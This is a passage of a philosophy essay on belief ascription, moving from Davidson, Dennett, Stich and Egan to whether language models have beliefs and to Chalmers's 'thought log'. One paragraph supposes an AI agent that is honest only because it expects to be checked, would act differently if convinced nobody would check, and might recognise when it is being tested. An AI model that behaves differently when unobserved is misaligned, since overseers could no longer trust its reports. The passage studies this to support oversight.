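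This is the weakest step. Tarski's condition implies that we can't write such a definition for a language we can't translate, but not that the language's sentences can't be true. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and one of them might use Davidson's reasoning to argue that there are no truths beyond their grasp. He would be wrong, and there may likewise be truths that cleverer beings could understand but we could not.

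Davidson considered a chain of languages like Stich's chain of believers, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replied that if a Saturnian claimed to be translating Plutonian, we would wonder whether we had understood him correctly. That is a good reason to doubt that we could ever be sure he was translating, but it doesn't show that his claim is false. The argument also doesn't exclude partial failures of translation, so a language model could share most of our concepts and still represent some things that no human language expresses.

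### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's interpreter predicts behaviour and does not need her subject to speak. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we trace the electrical events inside it, which would take far too long. From the design stance, we work out what its program will do, assuming that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, we ask what a good player with its information would do. Dennett calls anything we can usefully predict from the intentional stance an intentional system. We ascribe to it the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and then expect it to act rationally.

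Ascribing beliefs in this way involves no claim about a system's internal structure. Stich describes Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just as a woman named Mary would. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a different method, with different delays and slips. Dennett holds that anything we can say about Mary's beliefs applies equally well to Ruth's and Sally's. Fodor's content laws also covered people with different mechanisms, but Fodor, unlike Dennett, required each person to have an inner symbol for each belief.

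If predictive success is the only test, a thermostat believes that the room is cold. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests avoiding this result by ascribing beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this test, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

Critics accused Dennett of treating beliefs as useful fictions, and he answered in "Real Patterns" (1991). He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. His example is a picture made of 900 dots that shows five evenly spaced black squares. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a description of the squares is much shorter. If a faulty printer gets one dot in a hundred wrong, one can send the description plus a list of the nine exceptions, at about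 ten bits each. If the printer gets half the dots wrong at random, nothing shorter than the full list will do, and no pattern remains. On his view, belief ascriptions are short descriptions of behaviour that have some exceptions.

He thinks that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and both predict well, with no deeper fact about which of them was right. He answers the charge of parochialism by saying that the pattern an interpreter notices may depend on her interests and concepts, but whether it predicts anything does not. This answer defends the objectivity of belief ascriptions better than their scope, since an interpreter may have no sentences for the patterns in a very unfamiliar mind.

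### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich's main objection in the 1981 paper is that people are not rational. An ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. Yet we readily say that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for a nearby asteroid, or that Smith wants a chocolate bar that he knows will give him a week of hives. If beliefs are only what a rational agent would have, these explanations become incoherent, and so does the psychology of reasoning errors.

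Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings, a hard line and a soft line. According to the hard line, we can't explain people by their beliefs when they reason badly, and have to fall back on the design stance. Stich answers with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. We would assume that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

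Dennett had also argued that evolution would favour creatures with mostly true beliefs. Stich points out that false beliefs can be more useful than true ones. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about poison, but it will live longer.

On the soft line, we start with the ideal agent and then add the subject's known limitations. Stich prefers this line but sees no need for the ideal. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, and he supports this with two imaginary examples. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to prevent an explosion because nobody had yet proved the theorem that would have revealed the danger. We accept this excuse. Otto has memorised the rule that he must evacuate the building when a red light flashes, but when he sees the light he doesn't order the evacuation, and he says it never occurred to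 him. We don't accept this excuse, and we look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed, but Oscar's mistake is the only one we can imagine making ourselves.

Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981). He denied ever using "rational" to mean that an agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and said he used the word flexibly, as a general term of approval for good thinking. He also asked what the boy believes. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents, and the boy takes a quarter and hands back a dime and a penny. If he believes that a quarter is 25 cents, that 25 minus 12 is 13, that a dime and a penny make 11, and that 11 is not 13, we can't explain why he thinks he has given the right change. He must lack one of these beliefs or have failed to use it, but we can't tell which from what he has done. To explain the mistake,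 we need to know how he does sums, which is a matter for the design stance.

This reply is good but limited. "He's bad at sums" does explain the wrong change, as Stich says, but it doesn't tell us precisely what the boy believes. Stich can accept that, because he already holds that ascriptions are vague. However, Dennett's looser use of "rational" as a term of approval does not help much with the questions Stich had raised, such as whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory that whirling matter carries the planets around, or whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly in front of it or only some food. Interpreters are also likely to approve of thinking that resembles their own.

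The chess computer is a better case for Dennett. A weak player who wants to predict a strong program should look for the best move, not the one she would play, because her own habits would mislead her. The interpreter's standard here is success at a task, which works because chess, unlike most of life, has an agreed definition of winning.

### Robots and language models

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), Schwitzgebel counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists, who hold that readily observable facts determine what someone believes. He is one too, but he includes conscious experience among those facts. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. Brain states and low-level architecture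 matter only because they support these dispositions.

Schwitzgebel defends this by imagining that a friend, Jordan, has all the dispositions of someone who believes that the dungarees are hideous, but a very different internal structure. If we said that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would want a third word for what Jordan shares with ordinary believers, and we would use that word nearly all the time, because it captures what we care about. He also compares beliefs with personality traits. Psychologists can study extraversion without defining it by a brain mechanism, so he sees nothing unscientific in treating belief the same way.

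A system without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer on this account. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", which requires only the behaviour and the inferences. A language model believes* that P if it consistently says so when asked, relies on P when P is relevant, draws the obvious conclusions, rarely denies P, and does not change its answer without new evidence. He thinks we will also find it natural to say that a nursing robot "thinks" the pills are in the second drawer if it goes to that drawer after someone has secretly moved them elsewhere, and that people will eventually stop distinguishing belief* from belief.

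When Schwitzgebel tested models in early 2025, he thought they believed* that Paris is the capital of France but believed* few less familiar things. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. As with the lemonade stand, there is little point in asking which answer the model really believed, and Schwitzgebel would not try to decide. He wants ascriptions that are good enough for the purpose at hand, so he could call Mrs T an in-between case. That is reasonable for everyday use, but someone still has to put P into words and judge which outputs agree with it, so belief* remains as parochial as Stich said belief was.

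### Behaviour in many settings

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers who look for beliefs inside language models have started in the wrong place. One of their reasons is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. For example, a barrister may take her client's innocence for granted in court but not when he asks her for a loan. What she accepts depends on the stakes, whereas what she believes responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones could distinguish belief from acceptance. To do that, one has to change the stakes and the evidence and see what the agent does.

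The general point comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field around them. Researchers had studied their brains by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that such signals resemble communication from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

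Friedman and Duede treat a language model's environment as a conversation. Researchers can vary it by changing the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools the model can use, or how much of the earlier exchange it retains. The tests should be severe, meaning that a model lacking the capacity in question would almost certainly fail them. One of their examples is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views and then gave them a related choice. A model might say whether single-use plastics should be banned and then choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly.

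Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs. That helps if the aim is to know when to trust a model, but the study therefore doesn't settle the question they raised against probes. A model that argues for a view and then acts on it may have changed its belief, or it may be accepting a premise for the rest of the conversation. Telling these apart would require testing it again in a fresh conversation with different stakes. Friedman and Duede also accept that a result in one setting may not apply in another, and they regard slow progress as appropriate caution.

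*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, suggests that even unlimited testing might not settle what an AI system believes and desires. Following Quine and Davidson, it proposes that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, the running record of an AI system's attitudes that Chalmers hopes for would partly reflect choices made by whoever compiled it. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints on interpretation.

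Which interpretation is right matters for deciding whether to trust an AI agent. An agent that always reports its mistakes might want to be honest, or it might want approval and believe that its supervisors would discover any mistake it hid. Both interpretations fit everything it has done so far, but they predict different behaviour if the agent becomes convinced that nobody will check, so a severe test could in principle separate them. Quine's claim concerned interpretations that would still fit after every possible test, such as translating a word as "rabbit" or as "rabbit part", and it is less clear why anyone should worry about those. In practice, nobody can run every test, and a capable agent might recognise when it is being tested.

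### Why Grzankowski wants to look inside

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a machine is intelligent. He is responding to a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we have good reason to think her brain works much like an adult's, so we can infer that she solved it in a similar way. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, which has also been trained on much of the internet.

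He discusses several cases in which the right outputs come from the wrong process. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answer. Investigators discovered this by varying the conditions, as Friedman and Duede recommend. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up what to say next. No conversation within that length would reveal how it works. The machine could not exist in practice, because even if each turn allowed only ten sensible remarks, a conversation of forty turns would need 10⁴⁰ entries. But it seems possible in principle, and few people would say that it understands anything.

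Grzankowski thinks such cases fall short because meaning makes no difference to what the system does. To explain how it could, he uses an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If the animal learns to reach up whenever it is in that state, because doing so gets it fruit, then the state has come to cause the reaching because it indicates fruit. Dretske concludes that the state represents fruit, and that this helps explain why the animal reaches. His account does not involve an interpreter. Grzankowski thinks that training could give a network's internal states their roles in a similar way.

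Grzankowski compares two studies of small networks. In the first, a small version of GPT-2 had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone. Researchers traced its correct answer, "Mary", to parts of the network that find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Grzankowski regards this as pattern matching, which requires no grasp of giving. In the second, researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found activations that corresponded to the state of each square. When they changed these activations to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. Grzankowski considers this a possible spark of real intelligence.

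An interpretivist can accept both findings and treat them as evidence about untested behaviour. If the network only discards repeated names, it should also answer "Mary" when given "After John and Mary went to the shops, John hid the milk, and the only person who knew where it was was". Someone who understood the sentence would say "John". Researchers who look inside the network learn where to look for mistakes, and an interpreter who knew about those mistakes would not say that the network understands giving.

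Block's machine is harder for interpretivists, because its behaviour contains no mistakes to find. Dennett once conceded that we would change our minds about some "people" if we discovered that Martians were controlling them by radio. Stich pointed out that these puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. If we would still deny that they have beliefs, then our idea of belief includes something about how behaviour is produced. This supports Grzankowski against a purely behavioural interpretivism, but not Fodor's stronger claim that each belief corresponds to its own inner symbol, since we could rule out puppets and lookup tables without requiring such symbols.

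## Replacing everyday content with a technical notion

Stich's 1983 argument depends on the assumption that a psychology whose laws mention content must sort mental states in the way everyday "that" clauses do. Psychologists could reject this assumption and still describe inner states as representing things, by giving "represent" a technical meaning that suits their theories, much as physicists did with "heat". Frances Egan and Robert Cummins argue that psychologists who build computational models already do something like this, and Chalmers proposes doing it for AI systems.

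### A filter in the visual system

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* uses an example from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Marr described a filter that operates early in visual processing. It receives the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, and its output shows where the intensity changes sharply. In Marr's official, mathematical description, the filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Roughly, it blurs the image and then measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing.

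A row of eight points is enough to show how this works. To blur the row, replace each number with an average of itself and its two neighbours, in which the number itself counts twice. Then, for each blurred number, add its neighbours together and subtract twice the number. (The brightness stays the same beyond both ends of the row.)

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
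| Light intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. A change of sign like this is called a zero-crossing.

The calculation is not specific to light. If the numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, the same filter would mark when the sound grew louder, and Egan thinks it plausible that each of the senses has a filter of this kind. The mathematical description therefore identifies the mechanism without reference to its surroundings or its use. It still gives the filter's states what she calls mathematical content. The inputs stand for the numbers that go into the function, and the outputs stand for its values.

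Marr wanted to explain how people see what is where, which requires facts about the environment as well as the mathematics. On Earth, a sharp change of intensity that survives different amounts of blurring usually comes from a physical boundary, such as the edge of a table, so computing the function helps people find the table. Theorists commonly describe this by saying that later states in the process represent edges. Egan calls this second kind of content cognitive content. In her view it belongs to an "intentional gloss" rather than to the theory proper, and the gloss shows readers how the mathematics answers the original question.

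She finds the same division in a theory of reaching by the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. To plan a movement, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 20), the result is (20, 15). A sailor who knows the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port can plot a course by the same subtraction. The gloss is about hands and cups in the first case and ships and treasure in the second.

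This puts Egan between Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Fodor holds that a mental state has its content essentially, and that some natural relation to the world determines that content. Chomsky holds that talk of what inner states represent is only an informal way of presenting a theory, and reflects parochial human interests. Egan agrees with Chomsky that theories of vision do not need such content in their explanatory core. But people describe the ability to see as representing things correctly or incorrectly, so a theorist must use those terms to show that the theory explains that ability. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026), a review of Egan's recent book, describes her position as an alternative both to realism about content and to treating content as a fiction.

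### Edges, shadows and edgedows

On Egan's account, causal facts limit what a theorist can say a state represents, but they do not determine a single answer. The state that makes a frog snap at a fly might represent a fly, food, or any small dark moving thing, and Egan calls it a fool's errand to look for the one correct candidate. The choice depends partly on which ability the theorist wants to explain and partly on what readers will find easy to follow.

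She makes the point with a story about an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. An identical mechanism exists on a version of Twin Earth where light behaves differently, so the same states vary with shadows. Tracking shadows there helps an organism see what is around it, just as tracking edges does here. A publisher asks a textbook author for a single edition on Visua that will sell on both planets. The author can't say that the mechanism represents edges or that it represents shadows, so he invents the word "edgedow" to cover both. Sales on Earth collapse. Readers dislike the new word and need an appendix explaining how edgedows relate to the edges they wanted to know about.

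"Edgedow" is less tied to one environment than "edge", but it is less useful to people on Earth. Egan concludes that a computational psychology meant to cover every possible environment would probably not assign anything like ordinary content. She accepts that content depends on the interests of the people who ascribe it, but she limits this dependence to the gloss. The function, the algorithm and the facts about light are the same whatever the readers' interests.

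Whether an output counts as an error also depends on the gloss. In dim light, the filter may produce its usual "edge" output in response to a shadow. It is still computing the same function, and the output counts as an error only because the theorist is explaining how people find the boundaries of objects.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists cannot easily keep content out of the theory, because neuroscientists discover which brain signals matter by first looking for signals that correlate with something those signals might represent, such as the onset of a cue. The argument resembles Aydede's complaint that nobody could build a syntactic theory without starting from content. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that scientists look for a correlation or causal link between a signal and some feature of the experiment, and that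 such links do belong in the theory. A scientist may guess that certain cells represent edges and use the guess to decide what to measure. Once she knows what makes the cells respond, she can revise the guess or drop it. This seems right as a point about method. It also means that the cells would have the same causes and effects if another scientist had started from a different guess.

### How much Egan concedes to Stich

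In a chapter addressed to Stich, Egan (2009) argues that content has an important role in scientific psychology for the very reasons he gave against it. Stich complained that content is vague, depends on context and varies with the observer. These are faults in the terms of a law, but they can be advantages in an explanatory gloss, which has to suit a particular audience.

Egan and Stich largely agree about the laws, since neither wants content in the explanatory core of a computational theory. But she does not accept his syntactic theory. In *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, a discussion note first published in 1989, Egan (2022) rejects his claim that syntactic theories capture more generalisations than theories based on content.

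Her account works best for perception and movement, where theorists can name a well-understood function such as subtraction. Any creature that computes the function falls under the theory, including Mrs T. But nobody knows of a comparable function for deciding to call an ambulance, and Fodor's case for content depended on examples of that kind. Language models raise a similar difficulty. Researchers know every multiplication and addition that a model performs, so in one sense they have a complete mathematical description. But they mostly lack a description in terms of functions that anyone understands, and without one a gloss has nothing to explain.

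### Cummins on what computational theories need

Robert Cummins reached a related conclusion in *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989). He recommended first finding out what role the idea of representation plays in a particular scientific theory, and then asking what representation would have to be to play that role. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992), Stich contrasts this with the usual practice of philosophers, who propose a definition of content and test it against their intuitions about imaginary cases. He compares the two projects to two ways of studying disease. An anthropologist can describe how people in some culture think about disease, but anyone who wants to know what disease is would need to study medicine.

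Cummins applied his method to theories that treat the mind as manipulating symbols by rules. These theories class two systems together if they perform the same computations, whatever their histories or surroundings. But if Putnam and Burge are right about cases like Twin Earth, what someone believes depends partly on these things. Cummins concluded that meaning in computational theories is not everyday content, any more than "entropy is history". He also thought it naive to expect neuroscience, neural-network models and everyday psychology to share one notion of representation.

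Stich welcomed this pluralism. If different branches of cognitive science use different notions of representation, there will be several correct theories of representation, and it makes no sense to ask which is the right one. But he rejected Cummins's further argument, which he had also made himself in earlier work, that computational theories and everyday psychology must be about different things because they describe mental states differently. People can disagree about the same thing, so everyday psychology might be about the states in computational theories but mistaken about them.

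To decide, one would need to know what makes a word like "belief" refer to anything. Stich considers two answers and finds that both make the question trivial. If a word refers only to things that fit the whole theory behind it, any improvement to the theory implies that the things it was about don't exist. If a word can refer to something that fits hardly any of the theory, as the philosopher William Lycan suggested for "belief", it is hard to see why we shouldn't say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen. A theory of reference between these two would be easy to invent, but Stich came to doubt that anything would make it the correct one.

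### Stich's later position

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich no longer claimed that psychology had no use for content. He wrote that the jury was "still out" on whether a successful science could use categories based on it. He did not explain what had changed his mind, and Egan wrote her chapter as an invitation to do so.

In his reply, Stich first considers a way to reconcile Egan's view with his. If Cummins is right, Egan's question about whether scientific psychology needs content is ambiguous, because "content" could mean the everyday notion or a technical one. The two differ in the case of Mrs T. Most people would not describe her as believing that McKinley was assassinated once she had forgotten what death is. But a scientist modelling her visual system would describe its states the same way before and after her illness, because forgetting about death and presidents would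 hardly affect which features of the scene those states track. The technical notion therefore doesn't depend on how much the subject's beliefs resemble the scientist's. Psychology might need the technical notion but not the everyday one, in which case Egan and Stich could both be right.

However, Egan had also pointed out that some branches of psychology are not computational and do refer to beliefs and desires. Her examples were attribution theory, which studies how people explain one another's behaviour, and research on what infants believe about moving objects. Stich thought these were poor examples, because attribution theory was hardly flourishing and the claim about infants was controversial. But he supplied better ones, including the research on biases in judgment and on children's understanding of other minds that had surprised him after 1983. He insists that this work is scientific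 psychology. If it uses everyday content, as it seems to, then scientific psychology needs everyday content as well.

Stich had argued that everyday content groups mental states loosely. We may use the same sentence to describe a state in Einstein's head, in the head of someone with brain damage, and in a dog's head, although the three states have little in common. Yet psychologists who sort mental states this way keep making discoveries, and Stich does not know how they do it.

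He draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that much of science consists of building simple models and comparing them with complicated things. An ecologist might model foxes and rabbits with two equations that treat all foxes as alike. She can learn a lot from the equations without deciding in advance which features of the real animals they match, or how closely. Similarly, a psychologist who says that a child believes the toy is in the box may be using a simple system of beliefs and desires as a model of the child. The vagueness that Stich complained of would then be the ordinary flexibility of scientific models.

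This proposal suits Stich's theory unusually well, because he had always said that we ascribe beliefs by judging how similar people are. It explains why a loose standard of similarity need not ruin a science. But a model is useful only for things that resemble it in the right respects. The success of belief-desire models with adults and children is not evidence that they will work for a very different kind of mind, just as an ecologist who has modelled foxes successfully still has to test her equations on sharks.

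### Lewis's problem and the thought log

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. He calls this project propositional interpretability and sets it out in a rough draft from January 2025. He starts from "Radical Interpretation", the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 reply to Davidson's paper of the same name. Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man named Karl and nothing else about him in particular. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean, and to state his beliefs and desires both in his language and in ours.

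Davidson's interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour, whereas Lewis's can use everything that happens in Karl's brain. Lewis did not expect anyone to do this in practice, because nobody knows that much about a person. Researchers can come much closer with an AI system, so Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones. For a neural network, these are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and he adds any facts about the environment that turn out to matter.

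The solution to the problem would be what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running record of the system's attitudes. He gives a very simple example for a chess program, which amounts to this:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The program wins the game |
| Judgment, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | The program moves the queen to f8 |
| Action | The program moves the queen to f8 |

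Lewis suggested that each log entry name an attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence that expresses the attitude's content in a given context. Chalmers wants to allow attitudes besides belief and desire, such as supposing something for the sake of argument. A complete log would be impossible if a system that believes p also believes "p or q" for every q, since it would then have infinitely many beliefs. A log could instead record only the judgments active at the time, or a researcher could search for attitudes of a particular kind.

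He also describes two extensions. Reason logging would record which attitudes led to which others. In the chess example, it would show that the second goal came from the first goal and the judgment about the queen. Mechanism logging would record which parts of the network were responsible for each attitude. A log with both would let researchers check explanations by content against explanations by internal structure.

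To produce a log, researchers need a rule for deriving contents from computational facts. Chalmers finds two ideas in most philosophical theories of content. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about. For example, a neuron that fires when there is an edge carries information about edges. The second is that a state's content depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. The first idea works well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy, and the second often leaves several possible contents open. Chalmers thinks a good theory will probably need both, and admits that nobody has a complete one. In the draft, he still planned to add a section on interpretation methods based on such theories.

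Existing methods produce only fragments of a log. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) gave a language model short descriptions of an invented world and trained probes on its activations. One probe detected names, another detected countries, and a third detected which name went with which country. Together they could produce entries such as "Greg lives in Italy." The probes could find only the kinds of fact that the researchers had prepared for, and it is not obvious how to extend such methods to goals. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is unreliable as a log, although it is already in English and may mention goals. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that this text often gives false reasons for the model's answer, and it is also likely to leave out important steps.

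### Generalised attitudes

Chalmers agrees with the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland that the everyday terms "belief" and "desire" are crude, and expects researchers to replace them with better ones as they learn more about AI systems. He calls the replacements generalised propositional attitudes. The attitude may be something other than belief or desire, and the content may be something that no sentence captures well.

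A mouse's internal map of its surroundings is an example of the second kind. The map can be accurate or inaccurate, even though it isn't built like a sentence. A researcher can specify its content as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. If the mouse represents the food as being to the left of the nest, the content is the set of possible worlds in which the food is there. The researcher can describe this set in English without implying that the mouse has the concepts *food*, *left* or *nest*.

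Generalised attitudes remove one of the obstacles that Stich described in 1979. He imagined scientists who had listed the properties that made Fido treat something as a bone but still could not say what Fido believed. They can now say that Fido's state is accurate in just those possible worlds where an object with those properties is in front of him, whether or not he understands their description.

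But sets of possible worlds are too coarse to distinguish some beliefs. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so the belief that 2+2=4 and the belief that there is no greatest prime number have the same set as their content, even though they play very different parts in what a person can prove or answer in an exam. To tell them apart, a researcher has to add something about how the believer represents the content, and an obvious candidate is its role in the believer's thinking. Fodor faced the same choice in the case of Oedipus.

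### Chalmers's answers to three objections

Chalmers accepts that it may be possible in principle to explain everything an AI system does by its algorithm and inputs, and says that such an explanation will often predict better than one by attitudes. But he thinks that people would find it very hard to follow, that it would not tell them why the system acted, and that it may miss generalisations.

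Of these replies, only the one about generalisations bears on Stich's argument. Stich never denied that people find talk of beliefs convenient, and someone who insists on hearing a system's reasons has already decided to use content. Stich could answer the point about generalisations as he did about the pedestrian at the telephone, by saying that syntactic laws leave out the low-level details too. Chalmers therefore needs a regularity that holds across systems with different syntax, and chess programs provide one. Some search through millions of positions, while others rely mainly on a neural network's evaluation of a few. They may have no syntactic law in common, but if they play well, they will all tend to move the queen to f8 when they judge that this wins. Here Chalmers answers Stich's argument with the same kind of example that Fodor used.

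The second objection is that believing something may depend on facts about human psychology, so that Martians and AI systems could at most seem to have beliefs. Chalmers doubts that the word "belief" is so restrictive. If it is, he says, researchers can define generalised attitudes that do not depend on the details of the human case. He expects these to obey at least the familiar law that connects beliefs and desires with action, because he thinks this law is part of what belief and desire are.

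This reply concerns attitudes, whereas Stich's main worry was about content. Researchers can define "goal" so that it applies equally to people, Martians and chess programs, but they still have to state the proposition in each log entry. If they use English sentences, they will have trouble with exactly the minds that Stich thought our sentences could not describe. Chalmers recognizes this difficulty. He says that a log should allow for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and that researchers may need new notation to record them, even if imperfectly. He thus replaces everyday content with a notion that nobody has fully defined. This is legitimate, since Stich's argument was about everyday content, but it won't avoid parochialism until researchers can say what an entry in the new notation means and how to tell when it is correct.

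The third objection comes from Twin Earth. If content depends on the environment, a complete record of a system's computations may not determine what its attitudes are about. Chalmers says researchers can solve this by including facts about the environment in the data, by recording only narrow content, or by combining the two, using environmental facts where they know them and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they don't.

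Recording narrow content would satisfy Stich's 1978 principle that psychology should mention only what exact duplicates share. But he later argued that narrow content is still vague in the way everyday content is, as the descriptions show. The phrase about the clear liquid would fit identical language models on Earth and Twin Earth equally well, so differences in reference are no longer a problem. Differences in surrounding beliefs still are, because someone has to decide whether a model's state is enough like the ascriber's idea of a clear liquid, and an unfamiliar mind may have no such idea. Chalmers therefore has a good answer to the argument from duplicates but no separate answer to the case of Mrs T.

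Friedman and Duede's reply to the draft concerned the need for behavioural evidence. Another reply, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, warned that several conflicting logs might fit a system equally well. This argument assumes interpretivism, which Chalmers is not committed to, because he also counts information as a source of content. But he admits that use can leave content undetermined and that information works poorly for abstract ideas, so adding information may not always settle which log is correct.

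Egan probably wouldn't see the warning as an objection, because she treats cognitive content as a heuristic that depends partly on the theorist's purposes. On her view, two scientists can describe a frog's visual state differently without disagreeing about how the frog works. Chalmers needs more than that, because his log is meant to reveal whether an AI system has a dangerous goal. If two logs listed different goals but the same mechanisms, a researcher would have to use the mechanisms to predict what the system would do next.

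## Do language models have connected and separable beliefs?

Chalmers hopes for a thought log that would list a system's beliefs one per line, which assumes that each belief is a separate item that can act as a cause on its own. People also assume this when they talk about belief in everyday life, but it is in tension with another assumption they make, that a belief needs related beliefs around it. This second assumption is why most people denied that Mrs T, who had forgotten what death was, still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Researchers can test both assumptions on language models by trying to give a model one new belief and checking what else changes.

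### An argument from shared weights

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some neural networks have no separate beliefs. They thought everyday psychology assumes that a person can gain or lose beliefs and desires one at a time, and that one can cause an act while another plays no part. Egan's 1995 reply gives an example of each. Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that he unplugged the phone, though he may have forgotten nothing else. Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could take her to the office, but today she goes only because she wants to send the email.

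Many networks spread every fact over all their weights. If a network instead had one unit for dogs and another for fur, the connection between them could count as its belief that dogs have fur. For an example of spread-out storage, suppose a very small network represents each sentence as a pair of numbers, multiplies each number by its own weight, and adds the results. A positive total means the network accepts the sentence.

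| Sentence | Input | Total with weights 1 and −1 | Total with weights ⅓ and ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seals have fur | 1, 2 | −1 | 1 |

With weights of 1 and −1, the network accepts the sentence about dogs and rejects the one about seals. Both weights contribute to both totals, so neither weight is the belief about dogs. A programmer has to change both weights to make the network accept the sentence about seals while keeping its total for dogs the same.

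Egan sets out the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon in four steps:

1. A network of this kind has no separate part that represents a single proposition.
2. So the representation of a single proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network does.
3. Everyday psychology implies that single beliefs do play causal roles in particular acts and inferences.
4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

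They concluded that in that case beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston.

Egan rejects step 2. A representation can be spread over many units and still have effects, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon gave no argument that it can't. The small network, for example, changed its answer about seals without changing its answer about dogs. Egan cites a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a programmer can add or delete one representation even though no single part contains it. She also argues that everyday psychology includes no theory of how the brain stores beliefs. By the age of six or seven, children use beliefs and desires to explain what people do, and there is no evidence that they have any such theory.

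Martin Davies raised a related objection in 1991. Someone who knows what a bachelor is can infer that Oscar is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies thought everyday psychology requires a single inner mechanism behind both inferences. Distributed networks often lack one. The researcher Paul Smolensky had admitted that the pattern for coffee in a cup has only a family resemblance to the pattern for coffee in a jar. Egan answers that in everyday psychology we credit the thinker with one ability, mastery of the concept, and leave scientists to discover how many mechanisms it involves.

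Her reply refutes the claim that shared weights alone would rule out beliefs. She still grants that everyday psychology requires something like separate beliefs, though she adds that Henry must also have forgotten that he unplugged something. So if a model has beliefs in the everyday sense, we should be able to change one belief and those closely related to it without changing most of the others.

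### Editing a single fact

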